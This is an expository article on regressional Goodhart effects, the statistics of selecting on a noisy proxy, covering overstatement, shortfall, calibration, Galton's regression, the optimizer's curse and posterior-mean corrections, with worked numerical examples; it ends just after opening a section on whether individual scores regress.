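# Conditions for regressional Goodhart effects when selecting on a proxy

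## What does regressional Goodhart claim?

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect of selecting on an imperfect measure. Someone selecting for a quality they cannot observe, such as academic ability, picks the people who do best on something they can observe, such as a test. High scores come partly from the quality and partly from error, so the people picked tend to have less of the quality than their scores suggested. The name combines regression to the mean, the tendency for a less extreme measurement to follow an extreme one, with Goodhart's law, an adage from economics about measures that stop working once people rely on them.

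Hunter College Elementary School in New York admits kindergartners on an IQ test. The essay *Genius Revisited Revisited* puts their mean IQ at 157 when they are selected and, from the correlation between early-childhood and adult IQ, calculates that they will average about 133 as adults, possibly less. IQ tests set the population average at 100, so the children would keep 33 points of a 57-point lead, or about 58%. This can happen without cheating, even with a good test. Five-year-olds with very high scores are more likely to have been lucky on the day of the test than unlucky. Children also change as they grow up, and this change counts as error too if the school wants to select able adults. The affiliated high school tests adolescents, whose scores predict adult IQ better, so the drop there should be smaller, according to the essay.

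*Identifying Academically Talented Minority Students* (Lohman, 2005) mentions that most children who excel on ability or achievement tests in primary school do not excel on similar tests in high school. This is about who stays at the top, whereas the Hunter estimate is about how far an average falls. The literature on regressional Goodhart uses the same name for both, and for two other things.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

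The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's "target" is the measure that people aim at. From here on, the target, V, is instead the quantity the selector wants, and the proxy, U, is the quantity the selector observes and selects on.

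In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. In the regressional type, selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the target. In the extremal type, cases with extreme proxy values differ in kind from the ordinary cases in which people observed the correlation between proxy and target. In the causal type, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the target. In the adversarial type, other people learn which proxy the selector uses and manipulate it for their own purposes. Garrabrant regards the adversarial type as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark. Some critics object that the regressional type is not Goodhart's law.

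In Garrabrant's model of the regressional type, U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the target and X is the error. A case with a large U probably has both a large V and a large X, so V will predictably lie below U. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) restates this model and adds that the error is normally distributed with mean µ and variance σ², and that the selector accepts every case whose proxy value reaches a threshold c. When the threshold is high, the accepted cases have higher target values than the rest, but their target values still fall short of their proxy values.

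Manheim and Garrabrant say that this happens "despite the lack of bias", but the proxy is unbiased only when µ is zero. If µ were positive, the proxy would overstate the target on average, even without selection. Their model requires the error to be normal but doesn't specify how the target varies across cases.

### Nine applicants

A distribution describes how often each value of a quantity occurs. Its mean is the average value, and its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures a typical distance from the mean. IQ scores roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

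The tails of a distribution are the parts far from its centre. The tails of a normal distribution thin out very fast. It puts about one person in 44 above 130 on the IQ scale, one in 740 above 145 and one in 32,000 above 160. An exponential distribution thins by a constant factor with each equal step outward. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. A skewed distribution, such as that of incomes, stretches further to one side of its centre than to the other.

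Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A conditional average is the average of one quantity over the cases where another quantity has a given value or passes a cutoff.

In an invented example, nine applicants take a test. Their abilities are 90, 100 or 110, and the test errs by −10, 0 or +10. Each combination of ability and error occurs once, so the error is independent of ability. The cells show the test scores.

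| | Ability 90 | Ability 100 | Ability 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error −10 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Error 0 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Error +10 | 100 | 110 | 120 |

The errors in each column of the table cancel, so the test is an unbiased proxy, meaning that its error averages zero at every value of the target. But a school sees only the scores and has to infer ability from them. The applicant who scored 120 has ability 110. The two who scored 110 have an average ability of 105, and the two who scored 90 have an average ability of 95. The test is therefore badly calibrated, because a calibrated proxy is one for which the average target value among cases with a given proxy value equals that proxy value.

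In this example, average ability at a given score is exactly halfway between that score and 100, because ability and error vary equally. The course notes *statistical traps*, which treat a score as skill plus luck, show more generally that regression is weaker when skill varies more, because luck then accounts for a smaller share of the variation in scores.

A school can select from such a pool in three ways. It can set a cutoff and take everyone who reaches it, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's model. It can take a top fraction, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's setup. Or it can take only the highest scorer among n applicants, called the best of n. In a large and stable population, a cutoff and a top fraction are equivalent, since every cutoff admits some fraction. When the pool changes, the fraction admitted can change under a cutoff, while the score needed for admission can change under a top fraction.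 Stricter selection means a higher cutoff, a smaller fraction or a larger n.

### Four claims under one name

Writers use "regressional Goodhart" for four claims, each of which holds under its own conditions: that the proxy overstates the target values of those selected, that those selected do worse on the target than people chosen on the target itself, that the gains in the target shrink as selection gets stricter, and that the proxy predicts the target less well among those selected.

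Suppose the school admits the top third. The three admitted applicants have scores of 120, 110 and 110, which average 113.3, and abilities of 110, 110 and 100, which average 106.7. The scores therefore overstate ability by an average of 6.7 points, and this overstatement is what the formula U = V + X describes most directly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, identifies regressional Goodhart with the "optimizer's curse", the disappointment a decision-maker can expect after picking the option with the highest estimate. Overstatement only makes sense when proxy and target share a scale, which height in inches and basketball ability do not.

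If the school could have seen ability, it would have admitted the three applicants at 110. Selecting on the test lowered the average ability of those it admitted by 3.3 points, and this loss is the shortfall. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a version of the claim for proxies that merely correlate with the target: a typical member of the top p percent by proxy has a lower target value than a typical member of the top p percent by target. The case with the highest proxy value is therefore often not the one with the highest target value. This version doesn't require the proxy and target to share a scale, so it does apply to height and basketball.

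The school can remove the overstatement without reducing the shortfall. Suppose it works out that average ability lies halfway between the score and 100, and adjusts its scores to match, so 120 becomes 110 and 110 becomes 105. The adjusted scores are calibrated, so the admitted group now averages 106.7 both on paper and in ability. But the same three children get in, and their average ability is still 3.3 points below what the school could have had. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest type to beat ("just use Bayes!"), by computing the expected target value from the proxy value. Here, that corrects the school's expectations without changing which children it admits.

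The claim about stricter selection comes in several strengths. If the school shrinks its intake from all nine applicants to the top six, the top three and finally the top one, the average score rises from 100 to 106.7, 113.3 and 120, while average ability rises from 100 to 103.3, 106.7 and 110. Ability rises steadily, by one point for every two points of score. Other versions of the claim say that ability stops rising at some point, or falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law "weak" when pushing the proxy further is useless for the target and "strong" when it does harm. In their results, heavy-tailed errors are the dangerous ones.

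The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 among all nine applicants but 0.50 among the three admitted. The same course notes on *statistical traps* give the example of a city with five soccer leagues of different skill levels and a test of speed, coordination, strength and experience. The test could sort players across the whole city fairly well but be of little use for ranking players within the top league, where everyone would do well on it.

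This last claim is closest to Goodhart's own wording, and Manheim and Garrabrant build it into their definition of a Goodhart effect, which occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. Their model of the regressional type, however, is about overstatement. Their other name for this type, "tails come apart", refers to the shortfall, since the highest cases on one quantity are not the highest on the other. Their paper therefore covers three of the claims without separating them.

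Selection on a proxy can still be worthwhile when the proxy no longer correlates with the target among those selected. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call an outcome "benign" when this correlation shrinks to zero while the average target value still climbs to its maximum. They prove that this happens when target and error are both normally distributed and the target varies more than the error. In that case, a school could be right to raise its test cutoff even if the test were nearly useless for telling its own pupils apart.

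In their "weak" outcome, the average target value stays below its maximum, and in their "strong" outcome, it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative correlation, so a "weak Goodhart's law" in one paper may not be one in the other.

### Benign, unavoidable, and safe to ignore?

*Goodhart Taxonomy* describes the regressional type as by far the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever proxy and target are not exactly the same. A selector who faces only this type should still choose the option with the largest proxy value, because its expected target value is still higher than that of the other options, even though the proxy will overstate it. If several proxies are available, the selector should use the one that correlates most closely with the target. To get an estimate without this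 bias, the selector can measure the winners again with a second proxy whose error is independent of the first. In the example, a second test of the three admitted applicants would average about 106.7.

"Hardest to avoid" cannot be right for every claim called regressional Goodhart, since rewriting the scores removed the overstatement completely. A proxy can also differ from the target without producing a shortfall. If each applicant's test score were exactly double their ability, the scores would differ from the target everywhere, but selecting on them would still pick the right people.

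The advice to take the highest proxy value holds only if the conditional average of the target keeps rising as the proxy rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems that optimize an imperfect score, derives this for a normal target with an independent error that is either normal or confined to a narrow band. The formula U = V + X does not guarantee it. For example, suppose a test nearly always measures ability exactly but occasionally, at random, adds 40 points. An applicant who scores 110 has ability 110, while one who scores 130 has ability 90 and received the extra 40 points.

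### Where the regressional type ends

MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Manheim and Garrabrant's article, illustrates all four types of Goodhart effect with height and basketball. Height helps a player, but the best player stood only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. This is the regressional case because height is one of several ingredients of ability, and selecting on height alone leaves the others to chance.

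The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m). His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he wore leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. In the causal example, height is instead the target and skill is the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that the two are correlated and takes up basketball. In the adversarial example, an aspiring professional player lies about his height.

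The causal and adversarial types do not arise when a selector only chooses among cases that already exist and that nobody has altered with the selection in mind. For example, picking out good basketball players is a sensible way to find tall people, even though practising basketball does not make a person taller.

The extremal type is harder to distinguish from the regressional type, because it too can arise from selection alone. Garrabrant separates the two by noting that only the regressional type occurs when the proxy and target are two correlated normal variables. He then alters that case by removing every point outside a disc. Picking the highest proxy value from a moderate number of points still gives a good target value. With enough points, the boundary determines the outcome instead of the correlation, because the chosen point lies at the edge of the disc, where the proxy is at its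 maximum and the target is only average.

The test with the occasional 40-point error resembles both types. Its high scores can mislead as badly as Wadlow's height would. But its error is independent of ability and follows the same rule for every applicant, so by the formula U = V + X it is regressional, the type Garrabrant calls benign.

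## What happens when the target and the error are both normal?

Garrabrant's word "benign" fits regressional Goodhart best when the target and the error are independent and normally distributed. The average target value then rises linearly with the proxy. A selector who knows the proxy's mean, standard deviation and reliability (r, the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the target) can calculate the overstatement, the shortfall and the gain from stricter selection.

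### Galton's heights

The straight line goes back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. His *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the same scale as men's, and averaged each pair of parents into a "mid-parent". The average height in his population was 68¼ inches (173 cm). Children differed from this average in the same direction as their mid-parent, but only by about two-thirds as much, so parents three inches above average had children about two inches above average.

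Galton thought that children regress toward the average height because they inherit from remote ancestors as well as from their parents, and the remote ancestors, who are of average height, dilute what the parents pass on. But his table also showed regression in the other direction, since a man's mid-parent differed from the average by only a third as much as he did. Ancestry can't explain this, because parents do not inherit from their children. Martin Bland calls the effect statistical rather than genetic (Bland, 2004). Galton himself explained the reverse case by noting that people near the average are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often the son of fairly ordinary parents than of very exceptional ones.

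Galton then drew lines through the points on his table where equal numbers of children fell, like the contour lines on a map. The lines formed ellipses around a common centre. On a chart with mid-parent height across and child height up, the long axis of these ellipses rises two inches for every inch of mid-parent height (calculated from his figures), while the children's average height rises only two-thirds of an inch. The average for a given mid-parent height lies where a vertical line at that height just touches an ellipse without crossing it, because the children along the line are most numerous there and thin out equally above and below. For tall parents, this point is below the long axis.

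The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies the same picture to Goodhart's law. The line of averages is flatter than the long axis of the cloud of points. Each extra unit of the proxy therefore raises the average target by less than the shape of the cloud suggests, though the increase is the same for every unit.

Galton posed the problem, without mentioning heredity, to the Cambridge mathematician J. Hamilton Dickson, who derived the ellipses from the normal distribution. Pearson compares their results in *Life of Francis Galton*. Galton's ellipses had axes in the ratio 10 to 5.1 and a tilt of 25°, while Dickson calculated 10 to 5.35 and 26.6°. The match is close, although Galton had smoothed his rough data before measuring the ellipses.

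The two slopes, two-thirds and one-third, differ because a mid-parent is an average of two people, and averages vary less than individuals. If we express each height in standard deviations from its own mean, both slopes become 0.47, the correlation. Spearman (1904) states the same rule for people whose arms are a given number of standard deviations longer than average. Their legs are, on average, ρ times as many standard deviations longer than average, where ρ is the correlation between arm and leg length.

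### From a score to an expected target

Suppose a test has a mean of 500, a standard deviation of 100 and a reliability of 0.64. The variance of the scores is 10,000, of which ability contributes 6,400 and error 3,600. The standard deviation is therefore 80 for ability and 60 for error. The correlation between score and ability is the square root of the reliability, 0.8.

The average target value among cases with proxy value u is

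E[V | U = u] = μ + r(u − μ)

where μ is the mean of both the proxy and the target. To derive this, split the target into a part that the score predicts and a leftover, W:

V = μ + r(U − μ) + W

With r as the multiplier, W is uncorrelated with the score. Score and ability have a covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) of 6,400, and the predicted part accounts for all of it (0.64 × 10,000 = 6,400), so the covariance between W and the score is zero. U and W are also independent. Zero correlation doesn't guarantee this in general, but it does when both quantities are built by adding and subtracting the same independent normal quantities. So W has the same distribution at every score, with an average of zero, and the formula follows.

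An applicant who scores 700 has an expected ability of 500 + 0.64 × 200 = 628, give or take 48, which is the standard deviation of W. About two-thirds of the applicants who score 700 have abilities between 580 and 676, and only about one in 15 has an ability of 700 or more. The 48 is smaller than the error's standard deviation of 60 because the school also knows how ability varies among its applicants, which narrows the range of likely abilities.

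At a score of u, the test overstates ability by (1 − r)(u − μ) on average, or 36 points for every 100 points above the mean. This is 72 points at a score of 700 and 108 at a score of 800. Below the mean, the test understates ability at the same rate, so an applicant who scores 400 has an expected ability of 436.

In standard units, the multiplier is the correlation instead of the reliability. A score of 700 is 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected ability of 628 is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of ability's smaller standard deviations above it. Mistakenly multiplying points by 0.8 would give an expected ability of 660, which is 32 points too high.

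A selector can check the formula without observing the target by using a second measurement, with an independent error, as a substitute for the target. The correlation between two such measurements is the reliability, r, because they share only the target. In Bland's example, two observers each took the pulse of 185 students, and their measurements had a correlation of 0.675. The average first reading was 72.6 beats per minute, but among students whose first reading was above 90 it was 100.2. The formula predicts an average second reading of 91.2 for this group, and the actual average was 90.4.

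### Selecting a top fraction

A school that admits everyone above a cutoff needs the average over a range of scores. Let p be the fraction admitted and z the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean. On the standard normal curve, whose height at t is φ(t), the average of the values above z is

i(p) = φ(z)/p

The slope of the standard normal curve φ at t is −tφ(t), so adding up tφ(t) over all values above z gives φ(z), the height of the curve at z. Dividing by p, the fraction of cases above z, gives their average, i(p) = φ(z)/p. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so i(p) is 1.755.

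The admitted applicants average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Because average ability is a linear function of test score, they average ρ·i(p) = 0.8 × 1.755 = 1.404 standard deviations, or 112.3 points, above the mean in ability. If the school had selected on ability itself, the average ability of those admitted would have been 1.755 standard deviations, or 140.4 points, above the mean. The table gives these averages for this cutoff and two stricter ones.

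| Fraction admitted | Average score | Average ability | Average ability if selected on ability | Overstatement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 675.5 | 612.3 | 640.4 | 63.2 | 28.1 |
| Top 1% | 766.5 | 670.6 | 713.2 | 95.9 | 42.6 |
| Top 0.1% | 836.7 | 715.5 | 769.4 | 121.2 | 53.9 |

Both the overstatement and the shortfall grow in points as the school becomes stricter, but the gain in ability is always exactly 0.8 times the ideal gain, since the same i(p) appears in both gains. The same holds when the school picks the best of n applicants. On average, the highest scorer among 100 random applicants will score about 751 and have an ability of about 661, while the ablest of the 100 will have an ability of about 701.

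In *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Linden (2013) tested these formulas on simulated medical costs with a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350. Linden selected the most expensive fifth of 10,000 simulated patients and measured their costs again, with no treatment in between. Their average cost fell by about $1,418 when the correlation between the two measurements was 0.25 and by $473 when it was 0.75. These drops matched the formulas to within a dollar. Because Linden drew the costs from a normal distribution, the simulation confirms the algebra but can't show that real costs behave this way.

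### Why stricter selection keeps paying

In the example, going from the top 10% to the top 1% raises average ability by 58 points, and going on to the top 0.1% raises it by another 45. Each tenfold cut in the intake adds less than the one before, but the average can keep rising without limit. Hazel (1943), writing about selective breeding, measures strictness by the fraction kept and finds that expected progress rises almost evenly as the fraction falls from 1 to about 0.3. After that, each further reduction of the same size brings more progress than the last. This is consistent with the shrinking gains from tenfold cuts, because going from 10% to 1% removes nine percentage points and going from 1% to 0.1% removes only 0.9.

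The gains continue because ability and luck keep contributing to high scores in the same proportions. An applicant who scores 700 is 200 points above the mean, and on average 128 of those points come from ability and 72 from luck. At a score of 900, the split would be 256 and 144. The proportions stay constant because the tails of the normal distribution thin out quickly. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that such tails make one very extreme component much rarer than two moderately extreme ones.

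In the example, 200 points from ability alone would take 2.5 standard deviations of ability, and 200 points from luck alone would take 3.3 standard deviations of error. A split of 128 points from ability and 72 from luck takes only 1.6 and 1.2 standard deviations, respectively. Under the normal curve, this split is about three times as likely as 200 points of ability with no luck, and about 35 times as likely as 200 points of luck with average ability. Even the highest scores therefore tend to reflect high ability as well as luck.

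### Which results need normality?

Several of these results hold whenever the average target at a given score is a straight-line function of the score. If the error is independent of the target and both have finite variances, the line's slope is r, whatever the distributions. The overstatement is then proportional to the distance from the mean, and a group chosen by score keeps a fraction r of its lead. The pulse prediction requires only this, because it starts from the group's actual average on the first reading. Stricter selection still raises the average target if the line is curved, as long as it keeps rising.

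*A new coefficient* (Brogden, 1949), a paper on selecting personnel, shows that the gain is exactly ρ times the ideal gain at every cutoff if the regression of the target on the proxy is linear and the proxy and target also have distributions of the same shape. Linearity makes the selected group's average on the target ρ times its average on the proxy, in standard units. If the shapes match, the top 10% on the proxy average as many standard deviations above the proxy's mean as the top 10% on the target average above the target's mean. Normality is needed only to calculate that distance as φ(z)/p.

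Elliptical distributions, whose lines of equal frequency are ellipses like Galton's, meet both conditions when their variances are finite. The normal distribution is elliptical, but so are some heavy-tailed distributions. Suppose score and ability keep the same means, standard deviations and correlation but follow a heavy-tailed elliptical distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The top 1% by score would then average about 904 on the test and 759 in ability, compared with 823 in ability if the school selected on ability itself. These averages are far from those under the normal distribution, but the gain is still 0.8 times the ideal. Ability and error are not independent in this distribution, because applicants with extreme abilities also tend to have large errors in either direction. The normal is the only elliptical distribution in which they can be independent.

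The margin is 48 points at every score only under normality. In the heavy-tailed example, it would widen as scores moved away from the mean. The formula for i(p) requires a normal proxy, and it can fail badly on real data. Linden also applied it to skewed health survey scores from 118 untreated people. The formula predicted that the lowest scorers would average 40.0 on the first survey and rise by 3.4 points on the second. They actually averaged 36.7 and rose by 8.3 points. With only 34 people in this group, the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

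The line can be straight when the target and the error are independent but not normal, as it was for the nine applicants. Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose (2011), in *On Conditions for Linearity of Optimal Estimation*, explain why such cases exist and why they are fragile. If the target and the error have equal variances, the line is straight only if they also have the same distribution around their means, as they did for the applicants. Other matching pairs exist at other levels of error, but the line stays straight at more than one level only when both are normal.

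Halving the nine applicants' errors to −5, 0 and +5 raises the test's reliability to 0.8, but average ability no longer follows a straight line as scores rise. Applicants who score 105 have an average ability of 105, while those who score 110 and 115 both have an ability of 110. A straight line would have given 104, 108 and 112.

If the errors are normal, the expected target plotted against the proxy score is an exactly straight line only when the target is also normal, according to *Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* (2024). The paper also cites a result that a nearly straight line implies a nearly normal target. But "nearly" here gives little weight to rare cases, so a line that looks straight over ordinary scores could still bend among the very highest, which are the scores a strict selector chooses.

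## Does the proxy's overstatement depend on normality?

The overstatement does not depend on normality. If a proxy is unbiased, so that its error averages zero at every value of the target, the cases above any cutoff have an average proxy value at least as high as their average target value. This holds for skewed and heavy-tailed distributions, and even when the size of the error depends on the target. Normality only makes the overstatement easy to calculate, because it is then a constant fraction of the selected group's distance from the mean. Under other distributions, the fraction can change with the cutoff, and it can be zero at some cutoffs.

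### Why an unbiased proxy cannot understate

Since U = V + X, the overstatement for any group is the group's average error. Suppose a school admits everyone who scores at least t. Among applicants of ability v, it admits those whose error is at least t − v. If all of them pass, their average error is still zero. If only some pass, the school has kept the larger errors and dropped the smaller ones, so the average error of those it kept can't be below the average for everyone at that ability:

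E[X | V = v, X ≥ t − v] ≥ E[X | V = v] = 0

The average error of everyone admitted is an average of these figures, weighted by the share of admitted applicants at each ability. Each figure is zero or more, so their average is too, which completes the proof.

The nine applicants illustrate this. At a cutoff of 110, nobody with ability 90 got in. Of those with ability 100, only the one with an error of +10 did. Of those with ability 110, the two with errors of 0 and +10 got in, and their errors average 5. The average error of the three admitted applicants is therefore (10 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 6.7 points, which matches the overstatement calculated earlier.

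The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of ability, so the test could be much noisier for strong applicants than for weak ones. It doesn't require finite variances either. The error does need an average, because otherwise "unbiased" has no meaning, and a few extremely heavy-tailed distributions lack one.

Unbiasedness matters in practice because many real tests are biased at the top of their range. Suppose the nine applicants take a test with a maximum score of 100, so that anyone who would have scored higher gets 100. Six applicants now score 100, and their average ability is 103.3. The test understates their average ability because the maximum score makes the error average −10 for applicants with ability 110.

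### Picking the highest estimate

When a manager picks the project with the highest estimated value, the estimate to beat, unlike a fixed cutoff, depends on the errors in all the other estimates, so this case needs its own proof.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the problem. In their setting, the target is the value that an analysis would find with unlimited time and money, and the proxy is an estimate from, say, a $50,000 consulting study. A manager who always picks the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option with the highest true value "best". Then

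U(chosen) − V(chosen) ≥ U(chosen) − V(best) ≥ U(best) − V(best)

The expression on the left is the overstatement. Replacing the chosen option's value with the best option's value can only lower it, since no option is worth more than the best one. Replacing the chosen option's estimate with the best option's estimate can only lower it again, since the chosen option has the highest estimate. This leaves the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero because the true values alone determine which option is best.

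The middle expression also shows that the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the value of the best option available, so the average overstatement is at least as large as the average shortfall. The same argument works for the top ten out of a hundred, with group averages in place of single values. For the nine applicants, the overstatement was 6.7 points and the shortfall was 3.3.

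Smith and Winkler assume normal errors when they calculate the size of the overstatement. In their first example, several options have the same true value, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. They then consider three options with evenly spaced true values. The published figures for this case were wrong, so the table uses those from their 2007 correction.

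| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, and Ben-Haim's notes still use the old number. Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to a simulation error. Recalculating the example suggests that the old figures compare the winning estimate with the value of the best option rather than the chosen one. If so, the difference of 0.32 is how far the chosen option's value falls short of the best option's.

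The overstatement is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when it makes no difference which one is chosen. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a related point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate and that the decision can still be the best one available. He compares it to the winner's curse in auctions and tenders, where the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

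Selection causes less overstatement when the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, which may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. In a simplified version, two plans are equally good, and the estimate of each plan's value is equally likely to be $1 million too high or $1 million too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the winning estimate is too high by $500,000 on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average overstatement is zero.

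### High correlation without overstatement

The overstatement can also be zero when the errors are independent. Suppose half of the applicants for a job speak Spanish and have a target value of 10, while the other half don't speak it and have a target value of 0. Each applicant's test score is the target value plus an error of +1 or −1, with equal probability. The possible scores are −1, 1, 9 and 11, and the correlation between score and target is about 0.98.

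An employer with a cutoff of 5 accepts everyone who scores 9 or 11. These applicants average 10 on both the score and the target, so there is no overstatement. The cutoff falls in the gap between the two groups, so error never affects who gets in. At a cutoff of 10, the employer accepts only those who score 11, which overstates their target value by 1 point. Normal errors have no upper or lower limit, so whatever the cutoff, some applicants at every level of ability pass and others fail because of error. The overstatement is therefore never zero in the normal case.

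A score of 9 in this example also implies a target value of 10, which is further from the mean of 5. The target is further from the mean in standard units too, at 1 standard deviation above it compared with 0.78 for the score. An employer using the straight-line formula from the normal case would estimate the target at 8.8, which is wrong for everyone who scored 9.

### Unbiased and calibrated proxies

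An unbiased proxy can still overstate because a selector sees proxy values, not target values. What protects against overstatement is calibration:

E[V | U = u] = u

If the error averages zero among people at every score, it averages zero in any group the selector picks by score, whatever the cutoff or distribution.

Statisticians distinguish classical error, which is independent of the target, from Berkson error, which averages zero at every value of the proxy. For example, a health study may record each worker's exposure to dust as the average for that worker's job. Individual exposures vary around that average, but the workers with the highest recorded exposures are not, as a group, exposed to less than the records show. If the researchers estimate the job averages from a few noisy readings, however, the highest estimates will tend to be too high.

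Healy and Goldstein (1978), in *Regression to the mean*, describe another calibrated proxy. In the simplest model of inheritance through many genes, children whose parents have an average IQ 10 points above the mean also average 10 points above it. The correlation between the parents' average IQ and a child's IQ is only 0.71, so the proxy predicts any one child's IQ fairly roughly, but it does not overstate the average IQ of children selected by it. As with Galton's mid-parents, the parental average varies less than individual IQs, so the children are only 0.71 times as far above the mean as their parents when each is measured in its own standard deviations.

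Only a perfect proxy can be both unbiased and calibrated. When the variances are finite, this follows from comparing them. If the proxy is unbiased, its error is uncorrelated with the target, so the covariance of proxy and target equals the variance of the target. If it is calibrated, its error is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the covariance equals the variance of the proxy. If both are true, all three quantities are equal, and the variance of the error is

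Var(X) = Var(U) + Var(V) − 2 Cov(U, V) = 0

An unbiased proxy with any error must therefore be miscalibrated at some value. It must also overstate the target on average above some cutoff, since a proxy whose errors averaged zero above every cutoff would be calibrated. The Spanish test is accurate at a cutoff of 5 but not at 10.

An unbiased proxy varies more than its target because the error adds to the variation, while a calibrated proxy varies less because it leaves out the part of the target that it can't predict. In the earlier admissions example, the standard deviation is 80 points for ability, 100 for the original test scores, and 64 for the calibrated scores.

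### Replacing scores with posterior means

Bayesian statisticians call the average target value at a given score the posterior mean. They calculate it by combining the score with a prior, the distribution of the target before anyone sees the scores. Replacing each score with its posterior mean, for example 700 with 628 in the admissions example, calibrates the proxy.

The overstatement disappears because the score alone determines who gets in and the posterior mean already takes the score into account, so the selection gives the school no extra information. An applicant who scored 700 has an expected ability of 628, even if the school learns that 700 was the highest score in a group of comparable applicants, each with an independent ability and error. The posterior mean must take into account everything that affects the selection, including interviews if the school uses them.

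The adjustment left the ranking of the nine applicants unchanged, but it can change the ranking if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one applicant scores 680 on the usual test, whose error has a standard deviation of 60 points, while another scores 700 on a shorter version, whose error has a standard deviation of 80. Ability has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, and ability and error are both normally distributed. The usual test has a reliability of 0.64, so the first applicant's expected ability is about 615. The shorter test has a reliability of 0.5, so the second applicant's is 600. A school that compared raw scores would choose the second applicant, so using posterior means here improves the school's choice as well as correcting its expectations.

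The ranking can also change when applicants come from groups with different averages. Wainer (2000) illustrates this with Kelley's equation, which places an estimated true score between the observed score and the average of the person's group. For example, suppose two groups average 450 and 550 on a test with a reliability of 0.64 within each group. Someone who scores 500 has an expected true score of 482 if they belong to the lower-scoring group and 518 if they belong to the higher-scoring one. Healy and Goldstein find this unsurprising, since any expectation depends on what we know about the person.

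The method depends on having the right prior. Suppose the school wrongly believes that ability has a standard deviation of 120 points instead of 80. It calculates a reliability of 0.8 for the usual test and adjusts a score of 700 to 660. This is closer to the true expectation of 628 than the raw score was, but still 32 points too high. If the school believes that the standard deviation is 60, it adjusts the score to 600, which is 28 points too low. Neither mistake affects who gets in if everyone took the same test, but either can if the tests differ. A school that believed the standard deviation was 200 would hardly adjust the scores, and would again prefer the applicant who took the shorter test.

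A prior can also have the right mean and standard deviation but the wrong shape. An employer who assumed the target in the Spanish example was normal would adjust the scores of 9 and 11 to about 8.8 and 10.8. The group above the cutoff of 5 would have an average adjusted score of 9.8, although its average target value is 10. The raw scores were accurate on average for this group, and the adjustment made them too low.

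Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker is supposed to get the prior. One answer is to estimate it from the scores. If the school knows that the scores have a variance of 10,000 and the errors have a variance of 3,600, it can subtract to get a variance of 6,400 for ability. When the errors are normal, Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean from the distribution of the scores alone. Statisticians who estimate many quantities at once often shrink the estimates in a similar way, sometimes even when the quantities are unrelated. Stigler (1990) considers a Bayesian argument the best heuristic explanation of why this helps, since the shrunken estimates have the same form as posterior means under a normal prior. These methods need many comparable cases, which a manager choosing among three very different projects may not have.

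Ben-Haim's alternative doesn't use a prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option that could still meet it despite the largest error in its estimate, relative to that estimate's usual error. If the school requires an ability of 600, the applicant with 680 on the usual test has a margin of 80 points, or 1.33 standard deviations of error. The applicant with 700 on the shorter test has a margin of 100 points, or only 1.25 standard deviations, so the school should prefer the first applicant. If the requirement is above 620, it should prefer the second. This rule accounts for each score's reliability, but it doesn't give an expected ability for either applicant.

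### Does every score regress, or only the group?

Statisticians have disagreed about how generally regression to the mean holds. Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two claims, one about people with a particular score and one about everyone above a cutoff.

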